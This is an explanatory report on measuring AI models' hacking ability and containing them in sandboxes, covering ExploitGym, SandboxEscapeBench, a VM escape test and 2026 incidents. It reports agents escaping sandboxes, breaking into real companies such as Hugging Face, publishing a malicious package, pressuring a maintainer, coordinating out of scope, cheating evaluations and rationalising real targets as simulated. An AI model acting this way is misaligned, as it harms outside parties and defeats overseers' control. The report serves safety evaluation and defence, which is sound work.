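AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each of its shorter, self-contained tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

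The estimate is fairly stable for the period before those two models. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's results for software engineering imply a similar 4.2 months. The estimate is much less certain for the newest models. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

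The trend also depends on the token budget. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old and new models. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget to 50 million increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

Engineers who never work with the leading companies' models can also expect more capable agents soon. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Engineers who run a downloaded model choose its safeguards themselves, so they cannot count on a provider's filters to keep the model from attacking its sandbox.

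### Why testers switch safeguards off

Safeguards can hide a model's ability almost completely. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks without OpenAI's normal filters. When Wang and colleagues reran it with the filters on, the filters blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and none of the others got as far as working on an exploit. A tester who saw only the filtered results might conclude that the model could not write exploits.

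*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Pogorelec. Testing Fable's hacking skill would therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests through programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic turn off these filters for approved researchers. Turning them off doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks.

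Testers also give agents the tools that an attacker would have, and increasingly large token budgets. According to AISI, extra budget used to make little difference because many models soon stopped working coherently, but it matters a lot with recent models. About 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

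For these reasons, testers treat a score as a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves that a system can do it. Failure proves much less, because the model may have run out of tokens, refused, or given up too early. Opus 4.7 often gave up on ExploitGym after judging, rightly or wrongly, that a flaw was unusable. A model could also fail on purpose, though Anthropic saw no sign of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company.

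Successful results also need checking, because a score may overstate the skill a task was meant to test if the agent got the flag by a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The possibility that an agent is less skilled than its score suggests is only partly reassuring for containment, because a shortcut through the test environment may itself be a breach.

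### Testing needs containment, and containment needs testing

An engineer who wants to choose a sandbox based on a model's offensive cyber capability score needs a sandbox to measure that score. The methods that make the score more accurate also make the model harder to contain. With filters off, nothing outside the model stops it from writing an exploit against the sandbox. Tools give it more ways to attack, and a larger token budget gives it longer to look for a way out. The sandbox therefore has to contain the model in its most dangerous configuration before anyone has measured how dangerous that configuration is.

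One workaround is to predict the score from earlier models and add a safety margin. The margin would need to be large, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's forecasts and the second Mythos checkpoint scored higher than the first.

Testers could instead start with a small token budget and raise it only when they are confident that the sandbox will hold. This is safer, but a low score on a small budget doesn't show what the model would do with a large one. AISI is developing methods to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. Its stated reason is cost, but a reliable forecast would also let testers estimate a model's full ability without having to contain the model while it uses that ability.

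The usual solution is still to use a much stronger sandbox than the model seems to need. ExploitGym's kernel tasks partly do this, since each connection gets its own VM.

That protects the host but not everything around the test. The OpenAI models that escaped through a package proxy in July 2026 were running ExploitGym at the time. Separately, one of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In both cases, people learned something about the models' capability because containment failed.

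Testers may also misjudge how much a sandbox reveals. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Such information could help an agent plan an attack.

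The same skills can help defenders. AISI has used leading models to search its research platform for misconfigurations so that engineers could fix them. This makes the platform safer for testing the next model, but a better model may find mistakes that current models miss.

### Whether the scores measure real risk

Critics often say these benchmarks don't show what a model could do to a real organisation. AISI accepts much of this criticism. Its ranges have no active defenders and few defensive tools, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. ExploitGym's main scores come from targets with defences turned off, and the benchmark leaves out Windows and phone systems.

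The criticism is weaker when the target is the test environment itself, where the agent can already run code. Many test runs also go on for hours with nobody watching, so the lack of active defenders may be realistic. The criticism is somewhat stronger if a team monitors its runs and can stop them immediately.

ExploitGym still makes the attacker's job easier in some ways. It gives the agent a flaw to exploit, while an agent in a fully patched sandbox would have to find a new one. It also lets the agent reset the target after a failed attempt. A failed attack on a real host's kernel might crash the machine, which would end the run and probably alert someone. An engineer who keeps the host patched and its defences on can therefore expect a lower success rate than the benchmark's main score.

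The score may also be too low, because Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, while a busy testing team may run thousands of agents in copies of the same sandbox. An attack that works in only 1 of 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300.

Some of these differences make a benchmark score overstate the risk of escape and others make it understate the risk, so an engineer can't convert the score into the chance that a given sandbox will fail. A high score is a good reason not to rely on plain containers, but a low score is only weak evidence that they are adequate. Testers can estimate the risk more directly by telling the model to break out of a copy of the sandbox, as Marchand and colleagues did.

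## Experiments in which models were asked to break out of sandboxes

SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* announced it in March 2026 and describes it as the first systematic test of this kind. ExploitGym's kernel tasks resemble an escape, but SandboxEscapeBench uses the mistakes and flaws found in real containers.

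### Eighteen containers with planted weaknesses

In each of the 18 tasks, an agent runs in a container with a weakness, and the hidden text is outside the container, in the surrounding VM. Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves and wrote a working solution for each task to confirm that it could be solved. They used a fixed set of weaknesses that were already public, which gives every model the same test even though new zero-days turn up all the time. AISI keeps another set of tasks private for its own evaluations.

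Eight tasks involve the software that starts and runs containers, six involve the kernel, and four involve the software that manages large groups of containers. Some of the weaknesses are misconfigurations, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. Others are flaws that the maintainers have since fixed, but the tasks use versions of the software without the fix.

| Level | Tasks | What a solution takes | Estimated time for a security professional |
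|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Using an obvious mistake in the set-up | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | A well-known technique and a little exploration | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | Knowledge of a specific weakness, or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | 2 | Research, or an attack in several phases | 30 minutes to about an hour |
| 5 | 3 | Deep understanding of the system | 1 to 2 hours |

One security expert assigned the levels, and two others rated the tasks independently. Each pair of experts gave the same level to 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks and never differed by more than two levels.

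Inside the container, the agent can run any command and usually has full administrator rights. It has an internet connection but no search tool. Marchand and colleagues tell it that it is in a container, that its goal is to escape, that it is working for an ethical security company, and that it may do anything necessary. They don't tell it what the weakness is.

During development, models found four ways out that Marchand and colleagues had not planned and then closed. Two led into the VM through unchanged default login settings, and the other two used a different known flaw in the same outdated kernel. AISI comments that gaps occur in container set-ups even when security-conscious teams design them. To build a sound boundary once and keep using it, an engineer would have to find all such oversights before a model does.

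### The first results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, giving each one five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 escaped every time on levels 1 and 2, which contain the misconfigurations that AISI considers most likely in developers' tools and hastily built tests. On level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of their attempts. According to the main text, no model succeeded on levels 4 and 5.

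The 40% average combines very uneven results. Each model escaped in 14 of 15 attempts at the same three level-3 tasks, and never at the other four. The chance of escape from an engineer's particular sandbox may therefore be close to either 0% or 100%, and the average over many sandboxes is a poor guide to which.

Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its attempts, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same family. Haiku failed in all 15 of its attempts at the three level-3 tasks on which Opus almost always succeeded. An engineer who had tested one of those three containers only with Haiku would have seen it hold every time and had no warning that it would fail against Opus.

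Newer models don't always escape more often. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in 50%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but records of the attempts suggest it was also reluctant. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed attempts. In about 46% of all its attempts, it wrote at least one message that looked like a refusal, often asking for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 kept trying until their tokens ran out, so their scores are better measures of skill. An engineer who chose a weaker sandbox because of GPT-5.2's low score would be relying partly on the model's reluctance, which different instructions might overcome.

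In another experiment, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness each container had. With small token budgets, this helped both models considerably, which suggests that finding the weakness takes up much of the early effort. With larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Marchand and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things while exploring on its own, and that the hints cut that exploration short.

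The paper gives Opus 4.5's overall score as 49% in the main results, 52% in the appendix and 56% in a later update. The first two probably differ because errors interrupted some of the runs. The appendix figures imply 44 escapes in 84 runs, or 52%, while 44 escapes in the planned 90 runs would be 49%. Neither count produces 56%. The appendix also lists two escapes by Opus on level 5, although the main text reports none. Both were on a task where Opus had found one of the unplanned escape routes, which may be why the main text omits them. These discrepancies don't change the comparison with Haiku, but differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

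### Newer models and a larger budget

Marchand and colleagues soon had to update the paper, because Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for some of the models, taken from the appendix.

| Model | Token budget | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
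|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
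| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview can't all be due to a better model. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the extra tokens.

Comparing models with the same budget avoids this problem. With 100 million tokens each, Mythos Preview escaped in 13 of 15 attempts on level 5, and Opus 4.6 in 5 of 15. On one level-5 task, Mythos Preview escaped in all five attempts and GPT-5.4 Pro in none. The container, instructions and budget were the same, so only the model can explain why the boundary held less often against Mythos Preview. The argument for coupling predicts this difference.

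The experts' ratings were a poor guide to how hard tasks would be for models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro and Opus 4.6 did reasonably well on level 5 but failed all 30 attempts at level 4, where Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10. The two level-4 tasks both involve the software that manages groups of containers, and the two additional experts had, if anything, rated them as easier. Ten attempts per model is a small number, but the results suggest that engineers can't rule out or expect an attack by a model based on how difficult a human professional would find it.

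SandboxEscapeBench can no longer measure how much better the newest models are, because any model at least as strong as Mythos Preview will score close to the maximum. A maximum score shows only that a model can exploit weaknesses that were public before the test.

### More tokens and more crashes

In the first experiment, the success rate rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase, whether from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or from 100,000 to a million, added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a large number of them.

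The smooth curve is an average over many weaknesses, and a single container may behave differently. On one task, nearly all the successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that escaping takes a minimum amount of work. On another, some successful attempts were short and others long, so several short attempts might do as well as one long one. An operator could therefore block the first kind of escape by limiting the length of each run, but this would do much less against the second kind if the operator started many runs. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of escapes at one budget, such as 100,000 tokens, doesn't show that the container is safe at a larger one.

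With 100 million tokens, the newer models' success rates on easy tasks continued to follow the log-linear pattern until they reached 100%. On harder tasks, the rates levelled off, largely because the models crashed the container or VM while trying to exploit it. After a crash, the agent could no longer run commands, and Marchand and colleagues counted the attempt as a failure.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failed attempts in which the model had crashed its sandbox |
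|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of its 90 attempts (84%). All of its failures were crashes, so it might escape more often if it were more careful or could start again. Marchand and colleagues counted crashes as failures because a crash in a real system attracts attention and ends the agent's access. This is reasonable where somebody is watching, but an operator can't rely on a crash to reveal the agent when most attempts succeed. In about a quarter of the crashes, the whole VM stopped responding, not just the container, which would have stopped any other sandboxes running on that machine.

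### The same test on an ordinary virtual machine

A supporter of the boundary view could object that all 18 containers had planted weaknesses, which correct configuration and timely updates would have removed. Marchand and colleagues agree that these measures matter, but recommend treating plain containers as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that operators should use at least a hypervisor.

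Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test of that minimum. The security company had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber through Patch the Planet, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* identifies the tester as Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the company. He told the agent to break out of the kind of VM he would normally use as a sandbox and read a file outside it. He strengthened the set-up after each of the first two attempts.

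| Set-up | Weaknesses the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VM on an older Linux release, with some updates missing | A kernel flaw published a few weeks earlier | The host crashed before the escape was complete |
| The same, with the latest kernel for that release | Two flaws that the maintainers had already fixed, but not in that release | Escape |
| The same, with the VM software rebuilt from the newest source code and unneeded features removed | Three zero-days, and one flaw whose fix had not reached that release | Escape |
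| Firecracker, a microVM | Kernel flaws that newer kernels no longer have | The host crashed, with no escape |

In the first attempt, the agent wrote its own exploit for the kernel flaw because none was public, and the exploit crashed the host after about an hour. Dinaburg counts this attempt among three escapes because he has no doubt that the agent would have succeeded after some more revision. By the standard of SandboxEscapeBench, the attempt failed and the agent escaped twice.

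The third attempt is the most important for the boundary view, because Dinaburg had done most of what a careful operator would do. The agent worked for about 12 hours with very little help, and gave up on several approaches before combining four flaws into an attack that worked reliably. One of the four already had a fix, but it had not reached Dinaburg's Linux release because nobody had classified the flaw as a security problem. The result shows that installing every update a supplier offers was not enough, but not that a VM on the latest kernel would have failed.

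Some simple precautions worked. The agent found a flaw in another program on the host but couldn't use it to reach the hidden file, because the host's access rules blocked that program from the relevant folders. It found another flaw that it could have exploited only if the VM had a display, and Dinaburg had configured the VM without one. According to a commenter on Schneier's blog, a maintainer of the VM software said in response to the test that one of the flawed features served only long-outdated versions of Windows and should be retired. Firecracker, a microVM, goes further in leaving out unneeded features. Dinaburg calls it a substantially harder target, but says the agent might have escaped from it with more time.

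The test has serious limits as evidence. It had one tester and one machine, with no repeated attempts at the same set-up, so it can't give a success rate. Dinaburg also tested only one model, so the test can't show whether an earlier one would have failed. He had switched off some of the processor's protections against hardware attacks, although the agent tried to exploit this and found the method too unreliable.

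The agent also had advantages that most sandboxed agents would lack. It started outside the VM and logged in to it, so that the crashes Dinaburg expected wouldn't stop it. An agent on the host may be able to look up exactly which software the host runs, which an agent inside the VM would have to work out. Dinaburg restarted the machine by hand whenever it froze, so a failed attack never ended the test. The agent could also download source code and research papers, and another commenter on Schneier's blog doubts that it would have had much success without them. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to treat network access as something that could help an agent escape, and not only as a way for data to leave.

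*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on stopping agents from cheating in programming tests, acknowledges that agents have escaped containers and found new flaws in VMs. It still assumes that both kinds of sandbox work as configured, because it expects programmes such as Patch the Planet to get such flaws fixed. That expectation is plausible in the long run for a small product like Firecracker, since a defender can use the same model to search for flaws before an attacker does. But in Dinaburg's second attempt, the agent needed only flaws that the maintainers had already fixed. Finding flaws faster doesn't protect a machine that receives the fixes late, and a published fix can show a capable agent where to look.

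### What an agent can learn without escaping

An agent can also cause problems without escaping its sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* explains how the agent OpenClaw worked out who was running it. AISI had asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was running. At first, AISI blocked all network access except internal proxies that connected the agent to language models.

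The agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings. It also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and reconstructed how AISI's internal systems handle requests to language models. With a single request, it obtained the names of more than a thousand customised models, which it used to construct a timeline of AISI's research.

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. Removing every clue may not be possible, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test. The agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about AISI's work.

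Some of this information could leak if the agent included it in requests to outside services. The information could also make capability scores less reliable, because an agent that recognises a test might behave differently, or deliberately do badly to seem less capable. An engineer who relied on the resulting score would choose too weak a sandbox. A flaw in containment can therefore distort the measurement of capability, which is the reverse of the dependence usually argued for. However, AISI had asked this agent to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would look for such information during ordinary work. It also doesn't show that this agent would have done worse on a test because of what it knew.

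### Escaping on request and escaping unasked

In the formula for expected breaches, these experiments help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. They provide almost no evidence about how likely a model is to make an attempt, because the testers told the models to try. SandboxEscapeBench also removes reasons for holding back by assuring the agent that it has permission to do whatever the challenge requires.

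A model that refuses when asked to break out of its sandbox may still break out at other times. GPT-5.2 often asked for authorisation when the task was openly an attack, but it might work around an obstacle in a routine programming job without treating that as an attack. Conversely, a model that readily escapes on request may never try to when its task doesn't call for it.

In a test by Anthropic, a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model gained access to the wider internet from a system that was meant to reach only a few services, and the researcher received an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

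Anthropic notes that this was not a full escape from containment. The model showed no ability to reach the company's internal systems or its own weights, the files needed to run a copy elsewhere. Anthropic later changed the model's training and has not seen equally severe behaviour from the final version. But a benchmark that stops when the agent retrieves the hidden text would have recorded this run as an ordinary success and missed the public posts.

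## Incidents of 2026 in which models reached outside systems

During hacking tests in 2026, AI models that were meant to attack only practice targets attacked the systems of companies and people unconnected to the tests. OpenAI disclosed one case in July, Anthropic found four in its own records, and AISI reported one in August. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

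The agents in these tests reached the internet in different ways. At OpenAI, they exploited software flaws to break out of a closed environment. At Anthropic, a mistake had left internet access open, and at AISI, the testers had allowed it on purpose. Only the OpenAI agents got out through hacking skill, though in all three cases that skill may affect what agents do once they are out.

| State of the boundary | Incident | How the agents reached the internet | What followed |
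|---|---|---|---|
| Broken by skill | OpenAI, July | Previously unknown flaws in a shared package service | Agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| Left open by mistake | Anthropic, four incidents found in July and August | A connection that the testers did not know about | Agents broke into several organisations' real systems |
| Open by design | AISI, July | Access that AISI had granted | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no resulting harm found |

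An early version of Claude Mythos Preview also broke through a boundary, in an escape that became public in April. But a simulated user had asked it to escape, so only its unrequested public posts resemble the behaviour in these incidents.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with the company's filters switched off. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a proxy, JFrog's package service Artifactory. Many agents shared one installation of it.

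Warning signs had been appearing for two months. On May 8, according to a technical report by OpenAI, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. A few days later, other agents that lacked files they needed began leaving notes for each other in the service, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time.

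On June 26, agents running ExploitGym exploited a previously unknown flaw and gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on July 4, and responders investigating the failure discovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the login the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

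Agents were online again on July 8 and then exploited another previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt service. On July 9, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox, the kind of escape SandboxEscapeBench measures. One then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it at first, but it got around them through the package service.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material that would help them pass the test. They found working login details for some of its users on the public internet and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, obtained administrator access to a group of its machines and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code in one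 place to controlling machines in several parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, although they recognised it was out of scope.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, six days after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking its internal infrastructure. Those agents had used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to take over the machine they were running on. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left on another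 company's service. They connected the two incidents on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of comparable scale, also took part. Many of the agents had tasks they probably could not have completed honestly. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

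### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes them. In August the company found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic reported in September that this wider search found no other cases as severe.

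All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by one outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. The incidents involved seven runs, each with between about 10 and 34 hours of active work:

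- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. This happened in four runs, in which the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
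- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach its practice target, and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the application was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In the three incidents reported in July, the models used basic techniques against common weaknesses such as poor passwords. They found no complex flaws, and Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt to escape. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

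Anthropic at first attributed these incidents more to how the tests were set up and run than to the models' alignment, mainly because the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now attributes their behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

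The open connection explains how these models reached real companies, but not why they continued after seeing signs that the companies were real. Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in its run, it noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued.

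### AISI's incident

AISI's incident took place between July 25 and 28, while AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models on the two ranges a total of 122 times. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. They had internet access, which made the test more realistic and let them download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. The agent also sent real people messages, some containing harmful code. Another agent publicly offered to collaborate with agents working on the same task and left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed those instructions.

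AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warns that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. In the terms of AISI's sandboxing toolkit, host isolation held, but the runs deliberately had no network isolation. On July 28, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

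As at OpenAI, difficult tasks seem to have contributed. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them not to use the internet against outsiders, because it had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

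The models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation is also a weak excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its real targets as simulated.

METR has published a report on OpenAI but does not appear to have published findings on the Anthropic or AISI cases by early December. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, and AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a related subject but is based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. The public accounts of what happened at Anthropic and AISI therefore still come mainly from the organisations that ran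 the tests and, in the AISI case, from the developer of the model.

### Whether all of these were set-up errors

Most of the six incidents described above resulted from mistakes in how the tests were set up, though people sometimes attribute all of them to such mistakes. Four resulted from an unnoticed connection, and a fifth from a decision to allow internet access that AISI now regards as a misjudgement.

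In the OpenAI incident, which did the most damage, the package service failed to keep agents off the internet because it had flaws that its maker didn't know about. OpenAI's technical report describes at least four such flaws that agents exploited between late June and mid-July. OpenAI had not left a connection open by accident, and configuring the service as intended would not have removed the flaws.

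OpenAI made mistakes. It gave many agents the same login, which helped them take over the service in June. Its staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, and its incident response leaders did not understand why the message board mattered. A more cautious operator might have stopped the tests before anyone attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already removed the shared login and blocked the known flaw when agents got out again in July. OpenAI fixed each weakness after discovering it, but did not keep up with agents that could find new ones.

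OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. If OpenAI made an error, it was in the threat model, which assumed a less capable attacker than the AI model it put in the sandbox. Checking that the sandbox matched its specification would not have revealed this error.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the OpenAI incident as more of a containment story than an attacker story. He argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome, and that an AI agent uses the same methods as a human attacker, so "the controls that stop one stop the other".

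Stronger passwords would have blocked some of the attacks by Anthropic's models, and an ordinary code review stopped the most serious attempt at AISI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied partly on login details that people had left exposed online. OpenAI concludes that old principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs and keeping systems separate, are as important as ever.

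McKerchar is persuasive about which controls to use, but he doesn't establish how strong they have to be. Installing every update doesn't protect a system from a flaw that nobody has reported. Keeping systems separate would have helped OpenAI, but a package service has to connect to the outside at some point to fetch new packages. OpenAI also warns that agents can find weaknesses faster than people and pursue many routes at once, so no single control should be assumed to hold. Good security practice has always included a threat model, which a good operator revises when the attacker becomes more capable. McKerchar's position is therefore compatible with the view that containment depends on capability.

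Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is probably true of those seven runs, since the models came across an open connection and used simple techniques. But that doesn't show that the intended isolation would have held against a model that tried to break it. OpenAI's environment was closed as intended, and agents with unsolvable tasks worked hard to find a way out. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox.

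Anthropic treats secure infrastructure as one of several layers of protection, and wants its models to behave well when the other layers fail. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave well. Both safeguards are hard to provide if the people responsible for model behavior and those responsible for infrastructure don't share information.

### Why the published rates cannot be compared

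Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access to real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but this doesn't mean that its tests were that much more dangerous.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody's real systems, while AISI counted runs in which an agent did anything beyond the scope of the test, even if the attempt failed. AISI's number would probably be much lower by Anthropic's standard, since the most serious cases AISI counted were unsuccessful.

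The denominators differ even more. AISI's 122 runs all came from one evaluation, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs from many evaluations in which it believed Claude could have obtained access. Since a model can't misuse a connection it doesn't have, a useful rate would include only the runs in which a connection was open.

The incident rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, and the incidents known by then involved seven runs, or one for every 69 million transcripts. This is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate, although the later search found one more incident than the July report. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had by then also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. If it found nothing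 in them and added them to the total, its rate would also drop, from 8.2% to about 0.025%.

The runs weren't independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same model attacking the same company in the same evaluation. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. We can't reliably estimate from a few such clusters how often a new test would go wrong, but they show that operators shouldn't treat thousands of runs as independent, because one agent's discovery can make the next agent's attempt easier.

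The searches also differed in thoroughness. AISI's staff could examine 122 runs closely with automated tools and expert readers. Anthropic's collection was much larger, so it had to rely on an automated search, which missed an incident the first time. Anthropic's figure is therefore best read as a minimum for the runs it searched.

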